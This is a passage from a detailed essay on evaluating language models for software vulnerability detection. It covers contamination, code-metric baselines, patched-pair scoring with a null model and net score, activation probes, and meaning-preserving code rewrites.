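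The usual remedy is to delete the comments and rename functions neutrally and consistently, so that the program still works. Risse and colleagues also describe a method by Rahman and others, who identified variable and function names that happened to correlate with the "vulnerable" label and stopped their model from using them on new code. However, comments and names sometimes carry real information that human experts use, such as a note that callers must check the length first. A model that does worse on the cleaned code may therefore have been relying on a shortcut, or it may have lost information relevant to the vulnerability.

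### Remembered vulnerabilities

Even perfect cleaning of the test code can't rule out *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A CVE has a public description, and often a published fix and commentary. A model trained on this material can recognise the function and repeat the published explanation, including the correct root cause. Its answer would look exactly like careful analysis, and inspecting the test code wouldn't reveal that the model had recalled it.

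Evertz and colleagues recommend testing on bugs disclosed after the model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. If a test includes bugs from before and after the cutoff, they suggest comparing the two groups. For older test sets, they suggest checking whether the model can reproduce the test items from memory.

Recent bugs are scarce. *VULPO* (2025) collected a fresh test set, but only 31 pairs remained after filtering. Training cutoffs can also be uncertain. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used vulnerabilities disclosed in September and October 2025 but couldn't establish exactly when the models' training data ended. It argues that there was no sign of leakage because every model missed one of the earliest-disclosed bugs. This is weak evidence, since a model could fail to remember one bug and still remember others.

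It is unclear how much contamination matters in practice. Evertz and colleagues deliberately contaminated a small model, CodeT5+, by fine-tuning it on part of the test set and its labels. Leaking a fifth of the test set raised F1 by 8 to 11 points. They then tested seven existing models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for contamination by giving them the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul, a newer dataset of real vulnerabilities, and asking for the rest. No model reproduced any of the missing halves, even approximately.

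A model that can't recite a function may still recognise it, so a failure to recite doesn't rule out contamination. But direct searches of training data also suggest that the overlap with test sets is small. *VulKey* (2026) used an official tool to search the training data of StarCoder, an open model, and found 13 of 435 PrimeVul test samples there. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) reports an average overlap of 0.7% for benchmarks in C and C++, although some benchmarks have much more.

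In the most detailed before-and-after comparison, Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models, the best known of them GPT-4.1-mini, on Linux vulnerabilities from before 2025 and from 2025. Average accuracy was 44.3% on the older group and 44.7% on the newer one. They also fine-tuned three models on existing datasets, and the models did not do consistently better on vulnerabilities whose CVE appeared in the training data. In 84% of the overlapping cases, the model couldn't have learned anything useful, for example because the dataset listed the CVE but didn't contain the vulnerable function.

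This is good evidence that a test function can share a CVE number with the training data without the model having seen the answer, but it is poor evidence that memory never helps. In both periods, GPT-4.1-mini called more than 90% of the fixed functions safe and also called nearly all the vulnerable ones safe. A model that gives almost every function the same verdict will score about 50% whatever it remembers. The same date also separated the two periods for every model, although some had training cutoffs in 2022 or 2023.

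Studies with stronger models or agents give mixed results:

- *JavaVulBench* (2026) divided its test by each model's own cutoff. Up to 59% of the vulnerabilities predated it, yet the four strongest commercial models did better on the later ones. The older bugs may simply have been harder.
- *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) describes an agent that reproduced known Linux kernel bugs, 58 from before the cutoff and 42 from after. Its success rate didn't depend noticeably on the date.
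- *CVE-Factory* (2026) found that agents repairing vulnerabilities did worse on those disclosed after the model's release. Qwen3-Coder, for instance, took 10.3 steps on average to make its first successful edit, up from 6.4.

*CVE-Factory* attributes the drop mostly to familiarity with the project, not to memory of particular fixes. The agents already knew the older code but had to explore the newer code. Human experts benefit from this knowledge too, so it isn't cheating, but it makes scores on famous projects a poor guide to how a model will do on a company's private code.

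Testing on new vulnerabilities doesn't remove the other shortcuts, either. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) reports an F1 of 78 on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, and takes this as confirmation that the model doesn't merely memorise. That may well be true, but developers wrote the new code in much the same style as the old, so any telltale words or proportions are likely to have carried over.

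### Scoring well by counting

*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch et al., 2025) tested how well a classifier can detect vulnerabilities from such proportions. *Code metrics* are simple measurements of a program, some of them more than 40 years old. The study used 23, including the number of local variables, the depth of nested loops, the number of `goto` statements and the number of times the code follows a pointer. None of them measures what a check compares or whether input can reach a copy operation.

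The researchers trained a classifier on these 23 numbers and compared it with language models on PrimeVul, which has about 225,000 functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable. Five of the models were fine-tuned for the task. The researchers gave the two GPT models only a prompt and tested them on a sample of 2,000 functions.

| Method | Parameters | F1 out of 100 | Variation in prediction shifts that metrics explain |
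|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.7 | 42% |
| Code metrics | 7 million | 20.3 | – |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.5 | 38% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 7 billion | 18.6 | about 0 |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.5 | 25% |
| StarCoder 2 | 7 billion | 17.1 | about 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not disclosed | 5.8 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | not disclosed | 5.3 | not tested |
| Random guessing | – | 4.4 | – |

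The metrics did as well as the best language model, within the margin of error. A classifier given only the number of local variables reached over 90% of the score from the full set. Leaving out any single metric made little difference because the others compensated.

Two methods can get the same score in different ways. They may answer different questions correctly, or the test may leave out context that a careful reader needs, so that the reader scores no better than someone who counts lines. Weissberg and colleagues therefore looked for further evidence that the models were using the same information as the metrics. They could recover most of the metrics from the numbers inside the fine-tuned models, and adding the metrics to those models changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average. The models' predictions also rose and fell with the metrics.

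That last result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. If long, complicated functions do contain more vulnerabilities, even a perfect detector would flag them more often, and its verdicts would correlate with length.

The stronger evidence comes from changing the code. For each function, the researchers retrieved the project's previous and next commits and applied those edits, so the altered code was still written by a developer. They measured how much each metric and the model's prediction changed, then fitted a formula to estimate the change in prediction from the changes in the metrics. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in prediction changes the formula explained. For UniXcoder it was 42%, which is a lot for a formula that uses no information about what the code does.

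Comparing a function with an edited version of itself removes most of the differences that make ordinary correlations hard to interpret, but not all, because a real edit changes more than the metrics. A commit that adds a loop and two pointers may also add a bug, in which case a model that reasons should change its prediction too. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden factors could make the metrics look more influential than they are. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the three small models relied on surface features, but it doesn't show exactly how much.

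The formula explained almost nothing for the two larger models. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these models used other simple features that the 23 metrics miss, reasoning that deeper analysis should have produced better scores. This is plausible but unproven, because wrong labels and missing context limit the score of even a model that analyzes code well. The team didn't run the editing experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o, and all seven models are much older than the leading models of December 2026.

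They recommend that researchers run a metrics classifier as a baseline on every new test, and this advice still applies to newer models. Training the classifier takes about ten minutes. If the classifier does as well as the model, the model's score is no evidence that it did anything more sophisticated. The comparison is worth making even on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, because a fix often adds lines, and length alone can then reveal which function is vulnerable.

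## Comparing vulnerable code with its fix

The two badge functions in the first section are a *patched pair*, a vulnerable function and the same function after the fix. In a paired test, an evaluator shows a model each version separately and asks whether it is vulnerable. The versions come from the same project and usually share nearly all their text, so the model can't tell them apart using most of the shortcuts in the previous section. To judge both correctly, it has to respond to the few lines that changed.

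Each pair has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | How a model could get there on the badge functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | flagged | cleared | It works out that the check stops long names, or just notices a check |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | It reacts to `strcpy` |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared | It assumes that nobody passes in a long name |
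| Reversed | cleared | flagged | It guesses, or takes the added check as a sign of danger |

*Pair-correct* is the share of pairs in which a model gets both functions right. A high value is better evidence of reasoning than a high score on vulnerable functions alone. However, a model that only detects a check can still get the badge functions from the first section right.

### The first results on PrimeVul

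Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced the four outcomes in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, along with PrimeVul, the dataset that several studies in the previous section used. To get reliable labels without checking every function by hand, they labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only one a security fix had changed, or if the official description of the CVE pointed to it. In samples they checked by hand, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. They also removed duplicates and tested models on newer code than they had trained them on. PrimeVul contains 5,480 pairs, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text.

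Models that had looked capable did badly on PrimeVul. StarCoder 2, for example, had an F1 of 68 on Big-Vul but only 18 on PrimeVul after fine-tuning on it. It classified 2.3% of the pairs correctly, mainly because it labeled both the vulnerable and the fixed version as safe in 88.3% of them.

Ding and colleagues prompted GPT-4 without fine-tuning it. Given two worked examples, it flagged both versions as vulnerable in 71.6% of pairs and labeled both correctly in 5.1%. Asking it for a chain of thought raised the share of correct pairs to 12.9%, still below the 22.7% achieved by random guessing. Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not outperform guessing. That conclusion is too harsh, because random guessing has an advantage on this measure that is unrelated to security.

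### A model that ignores the code

Cichoń and Dmitruk, who both work at a company called Striga, compare real models with an imaginary one that pays no attention to the code. This *null model* flags every function it sees with the same probability, *p*, and makes each decision independently. The chances of the four outcomes follow directly:

- It flags both versions with probability *p* × *p*, or *p*².
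- It clears both with probability (1 − *p*)².
- It flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one with probability *p*(1 − *p*).
- It does the reverse with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which is the same number.

If *p* is 0.8, the null model flags both versions in 64% of pairs, clears both in 4%, labels both correctly in 16% and labels both incorrectly in 16%. Its pair-correct score is therefore 16%, although it uses no information about the code.

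The null model's pair-correct rate peaks at 25%, when *p* is 0.5. Flipping a coin therefore scores higher than any model that gives nearly everything the same verdict, even if that model is usually right about the few pairs where its verdicts differ. The *net score* removes this advantage by subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones. The two are equal for the null model, so its net score is zero at every value of *p*.

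The net score also equals the share of vulnerable versions that a model flags minus the share of fixed versions that it flags. Pairs in which the model flags both versions count in both shares and cancel out. Readers can therefore use the two shares to calculate a net score for studies that don't report the four outcomes.

Real models flag some kinds of functions more often than others. A model might flag 90% of long functions and 30% of short ones, but its expected net score is still zero if it is as likely to flag the fixed version of each function as the vulnerable one. So a net score of zero means that a model's verdicts don't, on balance, move in the right direction when someone fixes the flaw, not that the model answers at random.

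The null model also shows what is wrong with F1 on such a test. Half of the functions are vulnerable and the null model flags both halves at the same rate, so half of what it flags is vulnerable. This share is its *precision*. The share of vulnerable functions that it finds, its *recall*, is *p*. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum:

F1 = (2 × ½ × *p*) / (½ + *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*)

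At *p* = 0.8, F1 is 1.6 / 2.6, or about 0.62. It rises with *p*, reaching 0.67 when the model flags everything. A model can therefore improve its F1 just by flagging more code as vulnerable.

With worked examples, GPT-4 got 5.1% of pairs right and 1.8% backwards, for a net score of 3.4 points. With a chain of thought, it got 12.9% right and 8.3% backwards, for a net score of 4.6. Both results are slightly better than guessing. The chain of thought raised the net score much less than it raised the share of correct pairs, because the share of reversed pairs rose almost as much.

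### What 68 models did

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs from their pooled set of C and C++ functions. They accessed seven through online services and themselves ran 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters. Each model judged each function three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They also ran the seven online models on five existing paired tests, including PrimeVul.

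Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six tests, F1 tended to rise with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions. The rank correlation was +0.86, where +1 means identical rankings. The correlation between F1 and pair-correct was only +0.16, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Choosing a model by its F1 on such functions therefore mostly selects for a tendency to flag code as vulnerable.

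Of the 68 models, 37 had net scores too close to zero to distinguish from the null model's, one scored below zero, and 30 scored 3 to 22 points. The results for four models show how much the choice of measure matters. The last row of the table is a null model that flags functions as often as GPT-5.2 does, about 88% of the time.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 out of 100 |
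|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 67.2 |
| Null model | 10.3% | 78.1% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 0 | 63.9 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 of the four and the lowest pair-correct score, which is barely above the null model's. It differs from the null model mainly in having very few reversed pairs. GPT-5.2 rarely gave the two versions different verdicts, but when it did, it was right 85% of the time.

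Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, scores higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on pair-correct. But it got 112 of the 1,000 pairs backwards, compared with 19 for Opus. When a model gave different verdicts on the two versions of the code, Qwen3-8B was right 65% of the time and Opus 90%. Much of Qwen3-8B's apparent success came from giving different verdicts more often.

These figures don't support a precise ranking. Grok and Opus both average 11.4 points over the six tests, Qwen3-8B averages 9.0, and GPT-5.2 averages 5.6. When Cichoń and Dmitruk compared models next to each other in the pair-correct rankings, they found a reliable difference in only 3 of 36 comparisons.

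The results also show that the models were not simply guessing. Opus flagged 63% of functions, so independent guesses at that rate would flag both versions in about 40% of pairs. Opus flagged both in 53%. Sixty-four of the 68 models gave the two versions the same verdict more often than independent guesses would. Their verdicts depended on the function's contents, but mostly on what both versions shared.

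Cichoń and Dmitruk checked whether their procedure had caused the low scores. When they had another model read each answer and extract the verdict, instead of searching for a fixed line of text, pair-correct changed by a median of 0.1 points. They also tested a higher token limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 failed to reach a verdict in 19.3% of its answers. Raising the limit to 32,768 tokens removed those failures but increased pair-correct by only about 2 points on the 90 pairs they compared, which is within the margin of error.

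Other studies also find that models differ more in how readily they flag code than in how well they recognise a fix. *TREAT* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both versions of 72.4% of PrimeVul pairs, while Qwen2.5-72B judged both versions safe in 81.3%. *Trusting the Tool* tested one DeepSeek model on 187 PrimeVul pairs with its reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning raised the share of vulnerable versions it found from 45% to 78%, but also raised the share of all functions it flagged from 36% to 69%. The net score, which is the share of vulnerable versions flagged minus the share of fixed versions flagged, works out at about 18 points in both modes.

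*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found a similar tendency to flag code as vulnerable in somewhat newer models. In its single-function test, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60% of the samples, Claude Opus 4.7 64.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68.7%. The paper argues for specialised security models as the remedy. Cichoń and Dmitruk's results give little support to that idea, at least for small models. The seven security-tuned models they tested, none larger than 8 billion parameters, had net scores between −3 and +4. All the models in these studies are older than the leading models of December 2026, which may not score as low.

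### Information the verdicts don't use

A model might give both versions the same verdict because nothing in its internal processing distinguishes them. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that works on a model's *activations* (the numbers the model computes internally as it reads). They trained the probe on labeled pairs from some projects and tested it on pairs from others. The probe scores each function, and it succeeds on a pair if it scores the vulnerable version higher.

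On six small open models, the probe ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly. The same models' written verdicts scored only 50% to 57%, counting identical verdicts for a pair as half right to make the scores comparable.

However, the probe might have been measuring length. The fixed version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that sees both versions and calls the shorter one vulnerable is right 87.5% of the time without considering what the code does. That is better than any of the probes. The rule gets the other 12.5% of pairs backwards, so its net score is 75 points, far above that of any model in the table. Neither pair-correct nor the net score can rule out this shortcut when a test shows both versions together and asks which is vulnerable. If the test shows them one at a time, a model can't compare their lengths.

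To separate length from content, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at the 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe still ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier based on the words in the code. So the activations contain information that helps tell vulnerable code from fixed code, but the verdicts mostly don't reflect it.

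This is a reason to doubt that low net scores come entirely from missing information, but it doesn't show that the models could have done better. The probe learned from labelled examples, and ranking two functions is easier than judging one alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk also didn't test whether altering the activations would change the verdicts, so it is unknown whether the models use this information.

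The probe probably learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add, which is narrower than recognising vulnerable code. The fix adds code in seven out of eight pairs. On the 125 pairs in which the fix made the function shorter, the median probe was right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. If a developer fixes a flaw by deleting a dangerous call, there is no new check to recognise. The probe's signal resembles the components that respond to safeguards in *Dissecting the Black Box*.

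### One FreeBSD function, before and after

A public dispute in April 2026 shows how much testing the fixed code can change the interpretation of a result. Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The flaw is similar to the one in the badge function. The code copies data into a fixed-size buffer, and the sender of a network message controls the amount.

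In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the function to eight smaller, cheaper models, and all eight found the flaw. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE, where Fort is the founder and chief scientist, builds and runs such a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

A reader, Chase Brower, then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability after the fix. Fort called this a fair test and ran both versions through the models three times each, publishing the results on April 9. Six models have complete results:

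| Model | Vulnerable version flagged | Fixed version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Three of the six models gave the same verdict on the fixed code as on the vulnerable code, so finding the flaw was no evidence that they had understood it. Fort acknowledges that the prompt probably led the models to look for vulnerabilities. The prompt also told them that the length came from a network packet.

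The models that flagged the fixed version most often argued that the length could be negative and so get past the new check. This is wrong, because FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned number, which can't be negative. Even if it were signed, C would convert a negative length to a very large positive one for this comparison, and the check would reject it. The models may have misjudged the check, or they may have decided that the code was vulnerable and then looked for an argument, and we can't tell which from their verdicts.

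In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, Fort tested the same flaw with a scanner that AISLE had built. The scanner has a model write a briefing on a whole file, search the file for flaws, and then review each suspected flaw sceptically over several rounds. Six models, three of them from the earlier test, found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the vulnerable file and correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the fixed file.

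The gap between the two versions grew from 33 points to 67, so the scanner did more than make the models flag code less often. GPT-OSS-20b, which had flagged the fixed function every time, cleared it every time and still found the flaw in the vulnerable version in two of three runs. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the follow-up counted only reports of this particular flaw as false alarms, while the earlier test required the models to call the fixed function safe. Both experiments also used only one vulnerability.

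### The 64 percent result

Most published pair-correct scores for models without special training are below about 25%. The main exception is *Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which reports 64.4% on the PrimeVul test pairs using small open models. The net score, calculated from the paper's reported errors, is about 63 points, so varied guessing can't explain the 64.4%.

Their system, Phoenix, works in three steps:

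1. A model receives both versions of the function, the description of the CVE and the developer's commit message. It cuts the code down to the lines that matter.
2. Another model uses the shortened pair, the description and the message to write a specification of secure behaviour. Its instructions call for a specification that the fixed version meets and the vulnerable version violates.
3. A judge sees one shortened version at a time, together with the specification, and decides whether the code complies.

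The specification is the reason for the high score. Without it, the best judge got 19.9% of pairs right, with a net score of about 15 points, even with the help of code that another model had shortened after seeing the fix.

Wang and Huang argue that this isn't leakage because the judge never sees the two versions together, and they compare the specification to what a human auditor learns from studying a patch. But an auditor who has the patch already knows what was wrong, whereas someone looking for an unknown vulnerability has neither the fix nor the CVE description, so the 64.4% doesn't measure how well Phoenix would find one. Wang and Huang suggest that specifications could come from a project's existing tests or security policies instead, which would be a fairer test, but they haven't tried it.

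The result does show that small models can often check code against a precise requirement, which is part of vulnerability reasoning. One failure involved a PHP function with a loop that was supposed to stop when a number fell below zero. The number was unsigned, so it could never be negative, but the judge saw a boundary check and accepted the code. The models in the FreeBSD test also overlooked that an unsigned number can't be negative, but there the mistake led them to report a problem that couldn't occur.

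### Other explanations for low scores

Some pairs may be impossible to judge from the function alone, as Risse and colleagues found for other datasets. Ding and colleagues raised the same objection to their own test. Missing context is a good explanation for missed vulnerabilities, but a weaker one for false alarms on fixes that add a visible check. In the checked badge function, a reader can see that no name will overflow the buffer, whoever calls it, but other fixes contain no such clue. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend building tests from pairs that a reader can judge from the function's text.

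Models tend to flag fixed code, and giving them more context and tools doesn't seem to stop this. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the whole repository for each of 500 vulnerabilities, before and after the fix. The agents were told only which class of weakness to look for. They could run up to 15 commands to search and read files, and had to name the vulnerable files or report that there were none.

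GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the best of 27 models at locating the flaws, although its F1 for naming the right files was only 23 out of 100. It correctly reported no flaws in 27.9% of the fixed repositories. GPT-5 Nano did so in 86.8%, but it almost never located a flaw, with an F1 of 2. The agents couldn't run code and were limited to 15 commands, which is few for a large repository, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent with fewer restrictions would perform.

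A model that flags fixed code may be right, because a fix removes one flaw and can leave others. Wang and Huang examined 97 cases in which Phoenix had flagged a fixed function and judged that 17 raised genuine security concerns. In QEMU, a program that emulates computers, the developers acknowledged in a code comment that the fixed code still didn't detect a buffer that was too short. In another project, the fix enlarged a buffer but added an unchecked `strcpy`.

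PrimeVul labels the same function from the mruby project "fixed" for one CVE and "vulnerable" for another reported later. A model that flags this function is wrong on one pair and right on the other, whatever its reasons.

The 17 cases are about 4% of the fixed functions in that test, far too few to explain why GPT-5.2 flagged both versions of 82% of pairs. But Phoenix was checking for one specific flaw, and a model that looks for any vulnerability has more chances to find a real one in the fixed code. The problem is worse in a whole repository, which may well contain other flaws of the same class. Scoring the explanation as well as the verdict would show which flaw the model reported.

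The wording of the prompt also matters, and Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's tests, a small Mistral model given a general question flagged 88.2% of vulnerable kernel code from before 2025 and 89.5% of the fixed code. When the prompt named the class of weakness to look for, those figures fell to 20.1% and 26.1%. The model flagged far less code with the hint, but it was no better at telling the two versions apart. A better prompt could still raise the net score of a stronger model, so these scores should be treated as results for a model and a prompt together.

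Finally, Cichoń and Dmitruk had no human scores on their pairs for comparison. Experts might do much better than the models, or they might also flag many fixed functions, especially right after being asked to look for vulnerabilities. The experiment by Braz and colleagues did not answer that question.

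## Changing how code looks without changing what it does

A patched pair changes whether code is vulnerable while leaving most of its text alone. Researchers also run the opposite test, in which they rewrite code so that it looks different but does the same thing. Here is the unchecked badge function after a rewrite of this kind:

```c
void print_badge(const char *a) {
    char b[16];
    if (0) b[0] = 'x';
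    strcpy(b, a);
    send_to_printer(b);
}
```

The variables have new names, and the added line has no effect because C treats 0 as false. A 40-letter name still overflows the buffer. If a model flags the original function but not this one, something other than the flaw affected its answer.

A *meaning-preserving change* is an edit that alters how code looks but not what it does. The simplest ones rename variables, change the spacing, or add comments or code that never runs. Others reorganise the code, for example by swapping the two branches of an `if` and reversing its condition. Huang and colleagues treat instability under such edits as one of three symptoms of a fine-tuned model that has only learned what vulnerable code looks like. The real commits that Weissberg and colleagues applied to functions could also change what the code did.

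A single changed verdict proves little, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2024) asked models about the same functions ten times. At the recommended settings, each of the five best models contradicted itself on at least one question. Evaluators therefore have to test the original and the altered code repeatedly and compare how often the model gives each verdict.

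### Checking that the meaning survived

Rewriting code can easily change its behaviour by accident. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of swapping the two sides of `a + b` in Python. The order makes no difference if both are numbers, but it matters if they are pieces of text, which Python also joins with `+`.

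No general method can settle whether any two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on partial checks. Compiling the edited program shows only that it is valid code, while running the project's tests shows that it still behaves correctly in the situations they cover. Mahmud and colleagues applied 14 kinds of edit throughout three Python projects, and about 43,000 tests all gave the same results as before. They call this evidence, rather than proof, that the edits didn't change what the programs do.

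Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, added two checks. They ran a fuzzer on each original program for 48 hours and compared how the original and edited versions handled the inputs it generated. They also confirmed that an input known to trigger the vulnerability still triggered it in the edited version.

Zhu and colleagues then reviewed 63 edits by hand and found that 58 left the behaviour unchanged, but five changed what the program did when a value was missing. In one, a missing name crashed the original program, while the edited version used a default. They accepted the five edits because the inputs in their experiment were never empty. In a test with yes-or-no verdicts, though, an edit that removes a crash might also remove a vulnerability, and a model would then be right to change its answer.

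### New names, same flaw

In one of the earlier tests of this kind on language models, Ullah and colleagues prepared 150 edited pieces of code and checked that a human expert could still identify the vulnerabilities. Changing names led models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2 to wrong answers in 26% of cases, and adding library functions did so in 17%. Some of the added functions changed what the program did, but not whether it was vulnerable.

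Renaming has had a smaller effect on some later models. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, built a test framework called VuLLMBench and used it on 22 models. The test code came from the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of more than 2,000 Java test cases. They renamed the variables, methods and classes and compared F1 scores, here out of 100:

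| Model | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 | 84 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 69 |
| Deepcoder (14B) | 72 | 66 |

Johnson and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences of a point or two may be chance. GPT-4o's drop came almost entirely from false alarms. It found 100% of the vulnerable cases before the renaming and 99% after, but the share of its flagged cases that were safe rose from 41% to 47%.

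Renaming made even less difference in *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 16 security puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent had to recover a secret text from a Python program, and it could run code as it worked. The nine models included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Overall, they solved 98.0% of the original puzzles and 97.3% of the versions with new names in the code.

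Names may still matter. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which used newer models and much larger programs, a set of simple edits that included renaming lowered agents' average success rate from 32.8% to 26.9%.

### A hundred edited Juliet programs

Lu and colleagues tested whether meaning-preserving edits affect a model's explanation as well as its verdict. They applied 26 kinds of edit, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, to 100 programs from Juliet, 20 for each of five weakness classes. They marked the lines containing the root cause and changed only the code around them.

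Each edited program had to compile, and two of the researchers independently checked that its meaning had not changed. Five programs failed these checks, and the team revised them until they passed. Juliet is much simpler than real software, which made these checks practical.

The score was a version of F1 that gave credit for a vulnerable program only if the model was right for the right reason, as judged by GPT-5. A model that flagged everything but gave wrong reasons would score zero. The ten models did as follows, out of 100:

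| Model | Basic prompt, original | Basic prompt, edited | Bug class named, original | Bug class named, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89 | 72 | 89 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 58 | 87 | 71 |
| Grok 4 | 69 | 24 | 93 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 23 | 96 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 12 | 69 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 12 | 67 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 19 | 44 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 | 24 | 51 | 58 |
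| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 9 | 20 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

The models' average score fell by 26.7 points, or half, with the basic prompt and by 14.5 points, or just under a quarter, when the prompt named the bug class. Lu and colleagues write the point differences as percentages. The only improvement in the table was by Claude Sonnet 4, whose explanations showed that it had detected the edits.

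With the basic prompt, QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, kept about four-fifths of its score after the edits, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a third. But Gemini did better than QwQ on the edited programs when it was told which class of bug to look for. It could evidently still recognise most of the flaws, so the edits hadn't made the code unreadable to it.

Gemini may have been using the usual look of a Juliet program to predict the type of flaw, much as human experts use beacons. Alternatively, the inserted code may have given Gemini more to flag, and the scoring counted anything flagged besides the intended flaw as an error. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how often the models changed their verdicts, because a model lost the same credit for flagging a program at the wrong line as for not flagging it at all.

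Lu and colleagues removed Juliet's telltale names and comments before making the edits, but they don't say whether they scored the original programs before or after that step. If they scored them before, the models lost the hints and the familiar look at the same time, and the drop overstates the effect of the edits. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40 on the original programs. I would expect a higher score if the hints had been visible, but that is only weak evidence that they were gone.

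The reported percentages also imply 50 vulnerable programs in the original set and 52 in the edited one, so the two sets may not match. A difference of two programs is far too small to explain the results.

### Agents on rewritten projects

Zhu and colleagues tested models from late 2026, including Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol. They gave agents whole software projects from CyberGym, a collection of known vulnerabilities, and told them each project contained one. The agents had to produce an input that would crash the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. They could read the source code but not build or run the program.

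The idea came from comparing successive versions of the same project. Two versions of Mongoose, a networking library, behave identically and contain the same vulnerability. They differ only in a small reorganisation of the code. An agent found the vulnerability in one version, but in the other it followed false leads until its budget ran out.

The researchers then collected 21 kinds of change that developers commonly make and had another model apply them to the test projects. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. Claude Mythos 5.2 fell from 48% to about 22%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful on the original code, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. With four times the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol levelled off at 41.7% on a selection of the edited projects, still below its success rate on the original code.

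These results are stronger evidence than a changed yes-or-no verdict, because flagging everything wouldn't have helped an agent. But the sample seems to have been small, since most of the published success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about ten projects with three attempts at each.

Zhu and colleagues also chose projects whose original version GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved. If versions of a program vary in difficulty, this selection favours easy originals and makes almost any rewrite look harder. To check, the researchers picked eight more projects at random. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate still fell, from 66.7% to 36.6%, so the selection probably doesn't explain the main result. Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the original code in training and lost that advantage when it changed.

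Agents that can run code seem to fail differently. When Honarvar and colleagues combined several kinds of inserted code and comments, success on their puzzles dropped from 98.0% to 64.0%, and the agents made nearly twice as many tool calls. Of all failures in the experiment, 97.9% came from reaching the token limit and 1.1% from repeatedly submitting a wrong answer. By contrast, of the failed runs that Zhu and colleagues examined, 80% ended with the agent submitting an input that didn't work.

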